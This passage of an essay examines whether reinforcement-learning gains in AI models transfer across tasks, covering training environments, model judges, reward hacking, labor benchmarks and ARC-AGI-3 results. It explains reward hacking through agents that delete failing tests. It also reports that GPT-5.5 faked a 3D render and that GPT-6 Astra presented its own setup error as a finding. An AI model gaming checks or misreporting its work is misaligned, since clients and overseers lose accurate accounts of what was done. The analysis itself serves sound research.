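Patel's hard cases are elections, companies, court cases and profitable trading. An election result is as clear as a passed test, but a campaign involves thousands of decisions and ends in a single win or loss. US senators serve six-year terms, so a candidate would need more than 40 years to collect eight results for the same seat, the number in one small GRPO group. The voters, opponents and issues would also change each time, so comparing the results would not show which decisions mattered. Researchers have long recognised that learning in a changing world that nobody can reset is an unsolved problem. Patel concludes that a model can become good at such work only if it learns from very few examples, as people do.

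Even in mathematics, not everything can be checked. In *AI and the future of math* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel discusses an example with Grant Sanderson of 3Blue1Brown. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later Évariste Galois reached the same conclusion by a route that led to group theory, the study of symmetry, which physicists and cryptographers now rely on. A program that checks proofs would give complete versions of both arguments the same reward, but mathematicians needed about a century to see how much more Galois's idea was worth. A model can practise proving things, but nobody has a quick test for whether a new concept will be useful.

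### Copies of real software

Coding has a further advantage because programmers have already written millions of checks for their own purposes. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) explain how developers turn these checks into exercises. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) Their example is SWE-rebench, a public collection of tasks built from 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Its makers kept only accepted changes that touched more than one file and came with tests. A language model wrote installation instructions for each project, and a program then ran the tests with and without the change. A task was valid only if at least one test failed without the change, every failing test passed with it, and no other test broke. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original pull requests.

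Developers can get more tasks from the same projects by adding bugs to working code. A model inserts a subtle error, or a program removes a loop or swaps two branches. The changed code becomes a task if it fails at least one existing test. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

Office work doesn't produce such tests, so companies have to build the exercises by hand. By January 2026, more than 35 companies were selling practice environments, according to Kourabi and Patel. Some hire programmers to copy the screens of sites such as DoorDash, at about $20,000 per site, and OpenAI had bought hundreds of these copies. At that price, 500 copies would cost $10 million, which is little for companies that spend billions on environments. Other firms copy Slack, Gmail or Salesforce and connect the copies, so that an agent in the middle of a coding task may get a Slack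 message asking for an extra feature, as an employee might.

Agents have become fairly good at this sort of work. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) tested them in business software covering eight areas, including personnel and customer service, and graded only the final contents of the databases. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 51% of the tasks, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close behind. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. Patel had predicted fast progress once AI could write faithful copies of software for itself. The improvement fits that prediction, but better vision or other kinds of practice could also explain it.

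Copying software makes a task repeatable only if everything that matters to the task happens inside the software. A copy of a shop's website does not contain its customers, suppliers or competitors. Developers can have other models play these people, but an agent that practises on simulated customers may learn ways of persuading them that don't work on real ones.

### Rubrics and model judges

Many tasks are easy to repeat but have no single right answer for a program to check. For these, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. For a question about a patient, the rubric might require the answer to name a dangerous drug interaction, recommend a particular test and avoid inventing a diagnosis. A language model judges which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the share of points earned. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories hire doctors, lawyers and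 finance professionals through contracting firms to write tasks and rubrics. Some companies are also trying to have models write the rubrics.

A reward model is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. It needs no list, and it scores any new answer by how much people would probably like it. Both methods extend practice to tasks such as giving advice, but the learner's reward then depends on another model's grading, which may be wrong.

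Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, tried to use a judge without letting it overrule the facts. For each attempt, a program checked the final answer and a neural network scored the reasoning. They ranked all correct attempts above all wrong ones, and used the network's score only to order attempts within each of these two sets. In a group of $G$ attempts, the one with rank $\rho$ gets the advantage

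$$A = 2 - (\rho - 1)\cdot\frac{4}{G-1}$$

which runs from +2 for the best attempt to −2 for the worst. In one of their examples, the judge's favourite among six attempts had a wrong answer. It ranked fourth, behind three correct attempts, and got an advantage of −0.4. The judge alone would have given it +2.

Pronesti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to assess whether clinical trials had flaws that could bias their results. Its average accuracy was 35.0% before training, 54.7% after training with the judge's ranking, 57.7% with the answer check and 59.5% with both. The answer check alone accounted for most of this improvement. On medical exam questions, the model trained with both scored 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for the answer check alone. The method needs training tasks with checkable answers, although they report that the benefit carried over to open-ended medical questions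 graded by rubric.

Work that consists of files is much harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, describes an attempt to replace human graders of freelance projects with an AI agent. The agent opened each piece of work in the proper application and decided whether a client would accept it. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it matched human graders on four older models. When they then tried it on two newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%.

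One of GPT-5.5's projects helps explain the gap. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, shapeless model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, and agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

The judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. GRPO also depends on comparisons, so a judge that scores every attempt too high may do no harm. But GRPO compares one model's attempts at the same task, which requires finer distinctions than telling a strong model from a weak one. If the judge scores the faked picture above an honest but plainer one, training will reinforce the fake.

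### Reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high reward without accomplishing the intended task. The training formula doesn't distinguish this from real success. Suppose eight agents try to fix a bug. One fixes it, two delete the failing test, and five fail. Three attempts pass the check, so the mean reward is 0.375, the standard deviation is about 0.484, and each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.29. Deleting the test gets twice as much total reinforcement as fixing the bug, because twice as many attempts did it, and it will probably be even more common in the next round. Once nearly every attempt passes this way, the groups no longer contain differences to learn from, and the model stops improving at the real task while its score is close to perfect.

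Reward hacking therefore limits practice most on the kinds of tasks developers are trying to extend it to. A model has almost no way to trick a proof checker, some ways to trick a set of software tests, and many ways to trick a judge that can be swayed by a good-looking picture. Developers can close each loophole they find, but a more capable model may find others they haven't thought of.

GPT-5.5's faked bathroom picture is a real example of work that would satisfy a careless judge. Pronesti and colleagues report that when a model exploited the judge during longer training, checking the answers and ranking correct attempts above wrong ones limited the harm.

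Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's, argued in November 2026 that this problem is most of the work of building general AI. Before a model can improve on a measure, someone has to turn a vague goal into a measure that the model can't game. Patel replied that AI research already has such measures. One is a model's error in predicting unseen text, which pretraining is meant to reduce. That is a good answer for AI research, but video editors and lawyers have no equivalent measure.

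### The student who practised too much

Since many tasks are hard to practise, the strong claim depends on transfer, meaning that skill gained on one kind of task improves performance on another. The best-known doubt about transfer comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever asked why models did so well on hard tests yet had so little economic effect. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when told about the second.

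Sutskever suspected that the choice of practice tasks was partly to blame. Pretraining uses all available text, so teams have little to choose. For reinforcement learning, they must decide which environments to build, and they want the next model to score well when it is released. They may end up building environments that resemble the public tests without quite meaning to. Patel jokingly described this as reward hacking by the researchers themselves.

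Sutskever then compared two students. One wants to be the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other finds the subject interesting, practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem ever set, generate variations and train models on them too. Such a model can readily recall every algorithm, but there is no reason to expect it to have good judgement about a large software project.

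The comparison explains how a high test score can mislead, but it does little to explain what the better student has, which Sutskever called the "it" factor. Patel suggested that pretraining might already supply it, but Sutskever didn't think pretraining had a human counterpart. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, but understands it more deeply. In 2026, models that had excelled at competition mathematics went on to solve open research problems, which counts somewhat against the comparison. Still, outsiders don't know how much research-level mathematics those models had practised.

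### Controlled studies of transfer

Researchers can test transfer directly on small models because they know exactly what those models have practised. In the most informative study, *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts each. They used the same training algorithm throughout and varied only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. One copy practised competition mathematics, with a program checking its answers. Another, which never saw a correct answer, practised open-ended conversation, with a reward model scoring its replies.

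| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| RL on mathematics, answers checked | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| RL on conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Imitation of mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 |
| Imitation of conversations | 46.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 |

The first two score columns show the percentage of problems solved. The last shows the percentage of comparisons in which a language model judge preferred the copy's answer to a fixed competitor's, after a correction for answer length.

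Practice on mathematics raised the coding score by 24 points, although the exercises contained almost no programming. It also made the model much better at conversation, but less than half as good as the copy that had practised conversation. An existing model of the same size, trained on more exercises with checkable answers (230,000 questions from many subjects), still scored lower in conversation than that copy, at 30.3. The judge's preferences may resemble those of the reward model, which would exaggerate the advantage of practising conversation, but Yin and colleagues found that the advantage persisted on another test after they adjusted for length and formatting.

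The copy that practised conversation improved at mathematics almost as much as the one that practised mathematics. Probably neither learned much new mathematics, and both kinds of practice drew out skills the base model already had from pretraining. That would fit the earlier findings about 13-number updates and borrowed tokens. It also fits the study's finding that most of the gain on checkable tasks came within the first 1,000 prompts. Yin and colleagues suggest another cause, that a good reward model may itself recognise correct reasoning. Practising mathematics did help more on AIME, their hardest mathematics test, where it raised the score from 7.7% to 14.3%, while practising conversation raised it to 11.7%.

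*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) had found the same difference between easy and hard tests a year earlier. It reports that practice in other subjects readily improved scores on easier mathematics and coding tests, but did much less for AIME and for LiveCodeBench, a harder coding test. Mathematics, coding and science all benefited from practice in other subjects, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when the model practised them directly. The paper attributes this to pretraining data, which contain much more mathematics, code and science than material of the other three kinds. If that is right, practice transfers well only to subjects the base model already knows, and the proponents most need it to transfer to unfamiliar ones.

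*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that practice on mathematics helped with puzzles but made coding worse, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues saw. Practice on code generally helped a model that already followed instructions, but it made a base model format its answers so rigidly that the grading program often couldn't find them in tasks other than coding. Some apparent gains and losses in skill may therefore be changes in formatting. Yin and colleagues checked for this in mathematics, where reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% and formatting errors were rare throughout. They did not report the same check for coding, where the gain was largest.

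*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-weight model trained on games gained 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a set of tasks labelled cognition, even though it did poorly on the games. The paper suggests that the model had learned to satisfy several constraints at once. But a model can hardly transfer a skill it didn't acquire, so this too looks more like practice of any kind bringing out an ability the model already had.

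Mathematics seems to be the most useful subject to practise. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated scores that a trained model can be guaranteed to reach on new questions, which are lower than its actual scores. Practice on mathematics raised the guaranteed score in every other subject, by as much as 25.9 points for general questions. Some of the other subjects also helped one another, but practice on any of them left the guaranteed score for mathematics about the same or lowered it. Practice on database queries lowered it the most.

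Transfer within a subject is easier to demonstrate. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models practised finding counterexamples, which show that a mathematical statement is false. Their success rate in real analysis, the theory behind calculus, doubled from 23% to 46%, although only 6.7% of the exercises came from that field. The models also did better on ordinary mathematics tests that didn't involve counterexamples. This improvement appeared only in the reinforcement learning stage, not in the imitation stage before it. Yin and colleagues saw a similar contrast, since imitating 5,000 mathematics solutions made their model worse at mathematics.

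These experiments show that practice transfers more readily than imitation on small sets of examples, and that it can improve skills nobody practised. But the models were small, the training runs were short, and most of the improvement was in skills the base model probably already had. The experiments don't show whether adding a ten-thousandth environment still improves performance outside that environment's subject, which only the large laboratories have tested.

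### Tests on real work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing those laboratories' models on work they haven't practised. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale collected 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, including product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and audio work. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human graders compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

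When the researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5% (6 projects). Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% (99 projects) in November, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

Some of the early rise came from better testing. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, from February 2026, judged that the first round had probably understated what the models could do. For the July round, the researchers gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 or $150 per project. They also added a critic, a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. But changes in setup can't easily explain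 why Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as two other strong models from the same autumn.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken a professional longer, unlike in coding, where success falls with length. Agents finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, which a skilled person does quickly. If agents had a general ability to work through problems, they should fail mainly on projects that are hard for everyone. Their failures seem to depend more on which skills the models have had the chance to learn, though weak hearing and vision would also explain them.

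Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its employees' work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards Epoch applies to its staff, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

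The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Even with many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. However, Epoch had already dropped one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it well on the first try.

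*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. However, two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason for caution about using models as judges in training.

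A model can have a high average score and still complete very few tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, from August 2026, describes a set of 91 office tasks on which Fable 5 had the best overall score but fully solved only 3%. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A reward based only on the obvious requirements would have counted many of the stronger models' failures as successes.

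None of these tests can measure how much of a model's performance comes from transfer, because laboratories don't publish lists of what their models have practised. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that spending had picked up on training material for photography, music and design, which are close to the kinds of projects in the Remote Labor Index. A model that has practised on a thousand floor plans might do well on the index's floor plans with little ability to generalise, and get the same score as a model that has never seen a floor plan but can combine its knowledge of geometry, drawing software and clients' wishes.

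### Spreading gains or separate skills

People who expect gains to spread can point to how reasoning models developed. Researchers first got them to work on school mathematics and simple coding problems, as Patel noted in November 2026, and the same models are now useful in many fields. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, according to Kourabi and Patel, so 18 months of improvement came from training after pretraining. On this view, practising in one environment also makes the model better at similar tasks, and as environments multiply, few tasks remain far from something it has practised. People who hold this view would expect a rise like the one from 2.5% to 41.3% on such a mixed collection of projects.

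The other reading is that each field needs its own training, and that models look more general because laboratories have trained them in more fields. Patel argued for this in December 2025, citing the exercises in Excel and web browsing that laboratories were buying. He argued that these purchases would be pointless if models were about to learn the way people do, since people don't rehearse every program they might use. Millidge had compared this approach to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software rule by rule, except that specialists now supply examples of their reasoning.

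However, Patel acknowledged that even a fast learner benefits from training in common tools, and that it is cheaper to teach a model to use a browser once than to have every copy learn it separately. The purchases therefore show that practice in a field is worth paying for, but not that a model couldn't learn the field without it.

Patel also cited a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model may get worse on contexts longer than those it was trained on. Patel asked how skill could transfer from office exercises to building a business if it doesn't even transfer from short tasks to long ones. He acknowledged that he might be reading too much into the remark, and he probably was, because Amodei was explaining a technical problem with long inputs that can arise even when the task is familiar.

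Differences between the leading models are consistent with either view of whether skill transfers between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Each company's model leads in a different field, as would be expected if the companies emphasised different skills in training. But the gaps are only a few points, so a model that is excellent in one field is at least very good in the other.

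Counting the exercises needed to add each new field would be a better way to tell the readings apart. If gains spread, the tenth profession should need far fewer exercises than the first; otherwise, it should need about as many. The laboratories must have such figures but have not published them. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that the answer may differ by type of skill, because gains on checkable tasks levelled off after a small number of prompts, while gains in conversation kept growing with more conversation practice.

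Neither reading helps much with skills that are too local for anyone to build a training environment for them. Patel described a dinner where a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and a job contains hundreds of such small judgements, which change from day to day. Building a training environment for each one would not be worthwhile. A new lab assistant learns them from a few examples and corrections, and a model would have to do the same.

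## Learning an unfamiliar task in one session

Optimists think a language model could pick up such local skills the way a new assistant does, even with its weights fixed, because practice on many different tasks would have taught it how to learn a new one. Researchers call this meta-learning and often test it with unfamiliar games, where the learner starts without knowing the rules and it is easy to count how many moves it needs.

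### Practising how to learn

Suppose a machine has ten buttons, and one of them gives a point per press. A model gets ten presses and can see the results of its earlier ones. If it presses at random throughout, it earns one point on average. If it tries the buttons in turn and stays with the one that gives points, it earns ten points when the first button is right, nine when the second is, and so on, for an average of 5.5.

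Now suppose developers train the model on thousands of these machines, each with the paying button in a different place, and reward the total score. No particular button is worth remembering, so practice can only strengthen the method of searching. After training, the model finds the button on a machine it has never seen, although its weights no longer change. Formally, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_N\right]$$

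where $R_n$ is the reward on try number $n$ at the same task, and the model can see what happened on the earlier tries. If developers scored each try separately, a failure that ruled out a wrong button would count only as a failure. Here it belongs to a series with a high total, so training reinforces it. The tasks have to vary, however. If the seventh button always paid, the model would simply learn to press it.

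The idea dates from at least 2016, but the best-known large demonstration is AdA (Adaptive Agent), which DeepMind described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA practised in a simulated three-dimensional world where the terrain, the goal and the rules for combining objects changed from task to task. Some rules were hidden, so AdA had to discover them by bringing objects together. It kept its memory when the world reset after each try. A program kept choosing tasks near the limit of AdA's ability. On new, hand-designed tasks, AdA improved within a few minutes, about as fast as human players. Larger networks, longer memory and more varied tasks all helped it adapt, as the optimists would predict.

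AdA was not a language model, but similar training also works on language models. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), Tajwar and colleagues trained a model on its own better attempts at text games such as twenty questions and Mastermind. The model also improved at kinds of games they had left out of training. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave a model several tries in a row at each task, had it write a reflection after each try, and let rewards from later tries count towards earlier ones. This method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a simulated shopping site. It also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks, though these still resembled the ones the model had practised.

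### How quickly people learn a game

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis and colleagues found that beginners became good at Atari games within minutes, while the best programs of the time needed hundreds of hours of play. In 2021, Tsividis and others compared people with a program called EMPA on 90 simple video games. EMPA represented its guesses about a game as a small program, ran that program to predict what would happen, and chose actions that would either test a guess or help it win. It learned about as fast as people did, but its designers had built in the ideas of objects, agents and collisions, and it received a list of the objects on the screen instead of the picture.

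Adults also bring such ideas to a new game. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey et al., 2018) measured how much this helps. The researchers' game had ladders, spikes, a key and a door, and people finished it in about two minutes. They also made versions with the same rules but without familiar cues. In some, plain coloured blocks replaced the recognisable objects. In others, players could not tell by sight which surfaces would hold them or which things were objects. People took more than 20 minutes when enough of these cues were removed.

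A reinforcement learning program needed about four million actions to solve the original game, while people needed a few thousand. Removing most of the cues hardly slowed the program, because it had started without the knowledge they draw on, such as that ladders are for climbing. Much of people's speed in new games therefore comes from what they already know. Even in the hardest version, though, people took only minutes.

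### Two hours of Atari

A program can also learn from little play without such knowledge. EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), started from random weights and played each of 26 Atari games for about two hours. Its median score was slightly above that of human testers who had practised for a similar time. Its average was nearly twice theirs, but a few very high scores raised it. On Private Eye, where points are rare, EfficientZero scored almost nothing.

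It learns so much from two hours of play by learning to predict the game. One part of the network predicts what will follow from each action, and before every move the program uses those predictions to simulate 50 steps, much as AlphaZero searches ahead with the real rules. It also returns to old positions and searches them again with its improved network. Training drew about 30 million positions from 100,000 recorded moves, so the program trained on each move roughly 300 times.

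EfficientZero needed little experience but a lot of computing. It had to update its weights throughout training, and it trained a separate network for each game. It shows that reinforcement learning can work without vastly more play than a person needs, but not that a language model can learn a game within a session.

### A millionth of what?

Patel's estimate that models are a millionth as sample-efficient as people compares their training with a human upbringing. The result depends heavily on what counts as experience. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child has met fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen. A hundred million words is about 130 million tokens. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 115,000 times as many, and Alibaba's Qwen3 on 36 trillion, about 280,000 times as many.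 By this count, a millionth is somewhat too low for these models, but not unreasonable.

The comparison doesn't account for how much more the models know. They can answer questions about tax law in dozens of languages, which no thirteen-year-old can do. But a model trained on only 100 million words falls far short of a thirteen-year-old, so the models' broader knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap.

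Counting only words also leaves out everything a child sees. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that vision supplies most of a child's data. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes per second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 115 trillion bytes, nearly twice the roughly 60 trillion in Llama 3's training text. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to speak and reason.

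Evolution is harder to include. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights of Llama 3 70B. That is too small for detailed knowledge of the world, but it could hold a good learning method and some useful expectations. These may matter more than their size suggests, as the 26-byte update did for mathematics. On this view, evolution corresponds to the work of the researchers who designed the model, which isn't counted as training data, rather than to pretraining, which would make the experience of countless ancestors part of a person's own.

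Sutskever made a related point in his conversation with Patel. Evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but mathematics and programming are too recent for people to have evolved specifically to do them. People still learn them from little data, which suggests to Sutskever that people have a better way of learning.

A person's childhood should count when we ask how much experience it takes to produce a capable learner, and models need far more of it than people do. Optimists ask how fast a finished model learns, and the fair comparison there is with an adult, because both have already learned from earlier experience. Researchers can give both the same unfamiliar task and count their actions.

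### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released a test of this kind in March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of short puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Each game has several levels and at most seven kinds of action. The player gets no instructions about what the actions do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, but they rely on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

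Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. A typical attempt took about seven minutes. For each level, the human baseline $h$ is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. If an AI system needs $a$ actions, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If people need 20 actions to finish a level and the system needs 40, the system scores $(20/40)^2 = 25\%$. If it needs 100, it scores 4%. An unfinished level scores zero, and a system that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on a level, which makes up for slower play elsewhere. Because the ratio is squared, a system that tries everything at random scores poorly. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

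Later levels count for more because they combine what the player learned in earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the levels are worth 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score. A system that finishes the first three at the human baseline and then gets stuck earns 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

A typical person would score below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, because many testers didn't finish and those who needed more actions than the baseline lost points.

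### From half a percent to 100%

The foundation publishes 25 of the games as a demonstration and keeps 110 harder ones private. It tests companies' models on half of the private games and reserves the other half for its annual competition. The leading models scored almost nothing at launch, but ARC Prize's *Results* and its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 record a steep rise:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
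|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% |

Part of the rise came from the harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. The original harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, using only its past moves and short notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead of cutting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

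According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted such settings as fair, provided that they are general-purpose and available to everyone. The foundation now reports results with its standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model chooses to write, and with an adapter that uses each company's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also used the adapter. Memory explains much of the difference but not all of the progress, since GPT-6 Astra with only its notes still scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol had two months earlier.

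With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that the best models either failed to understand a game or, once they understood it, played about as efficiently as people. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they won. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where things were, what the controls did and which moves to make next.

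But the model cost much more than a person. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Writing a program of the game

Other researchers built more elaborate harnesses, some of which have the model write a program that imitates the game. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version, in which the program predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen action. The harness checks the program against every move so far and reports any mistakes. Once the program fits those moves, the model can use it to search for a winning sequence without using up actions in the real game. The model then plays the sequence, and the harness stops it as soon as the real game differs from the prediction.

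EMPA had worked in much the same way, but its designers had to supply the language for describing games. A language model can write its own description in ordinary code. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games with Schema and 58.7% with Claude Code, Anthropic's standard programming tool, which also let it take notes and run code.

To see which parts of the system mattered, Zeng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the ten longest public games. The full system scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with written notes reduced this to 58.8%, and removing the check during play reduced it to 52.4%. In one game, the agent without that check assumed that refuelling stations worked more than once. It carried on for 42 moves after its prediction had failed, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

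A program can also fit everything seen so far and still be wrong. *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a box that always stops at a wall in column 7. The rule could be that boxes stop at walls or that they stop at column 7, and both fit the record until a wall appears somewhere else. A good learner has to guess which rule will carry over or find a move that shows which is right.

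More accurate programs don't always lead to better play, either. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (*Tycho*, 2026) compared four ways of using such programs with Claude Opus 4.8. Automatic repair after every wrong prediction produced much more accurate programs but scored 83.07%, compared with 88.49% when the model could choose whether to request a program. They ran each version only once, so the gap could be chance. Even so, a program that predicts a game's movements perfectly may still leave out the goal.

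Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached the same scores in *VISTA* without asking the model for a program. Their harness shows the model pictures of the game and stores every frame, so the model can enlarge any part of an earlier frame. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games this way. Rodionov (2026) found in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort could complete every public level with a description in words rather than a program, using 41% fewer actions than people. However, the model could still run small pieces of code.

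By late 2026, the extra components hardly affected the score. When Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison with four newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, every version of the setup averaged at least 98.68%, even without a program of the game. GPT-6.2 Sol completed the public games perfectly for about $31. Less than four months earlier, Claude Opus 5 had cost $2,986.

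All the scores for Schema, Tycho and VISTA come from the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones and which developers can study in advance. The foundation doesn't normally check such results. Some also use the better of two runs. For Schema's July paper, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the higher score. In the foundation's early tests, one specialised harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is better evidence of general ability, because it comes from private games and a harness that contained no advice about them.

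### Seeing or learning

The low scores at launch could mean that models were slow to learn or that they had trouble seeing the games. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by rewriting five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the private games at launch, cleared every level of all five. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The medians were almost equal, at 24 and 23, so a few slow levels account for most of the difference in the averages.

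This suggests that vision and spatial reasoning caused much of the original gap, but the harness for the text games also kept the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, unlike the original harness for the picture games. Five games are a small sample, and the text versions could not reproduce all the spatial logic. The switch to text may have made the games harder for people as well as easier for the model. Dubey and colleagues had found that people slow down greatly when they lose familiar visual cues, and a line of letters and symbols has very few.

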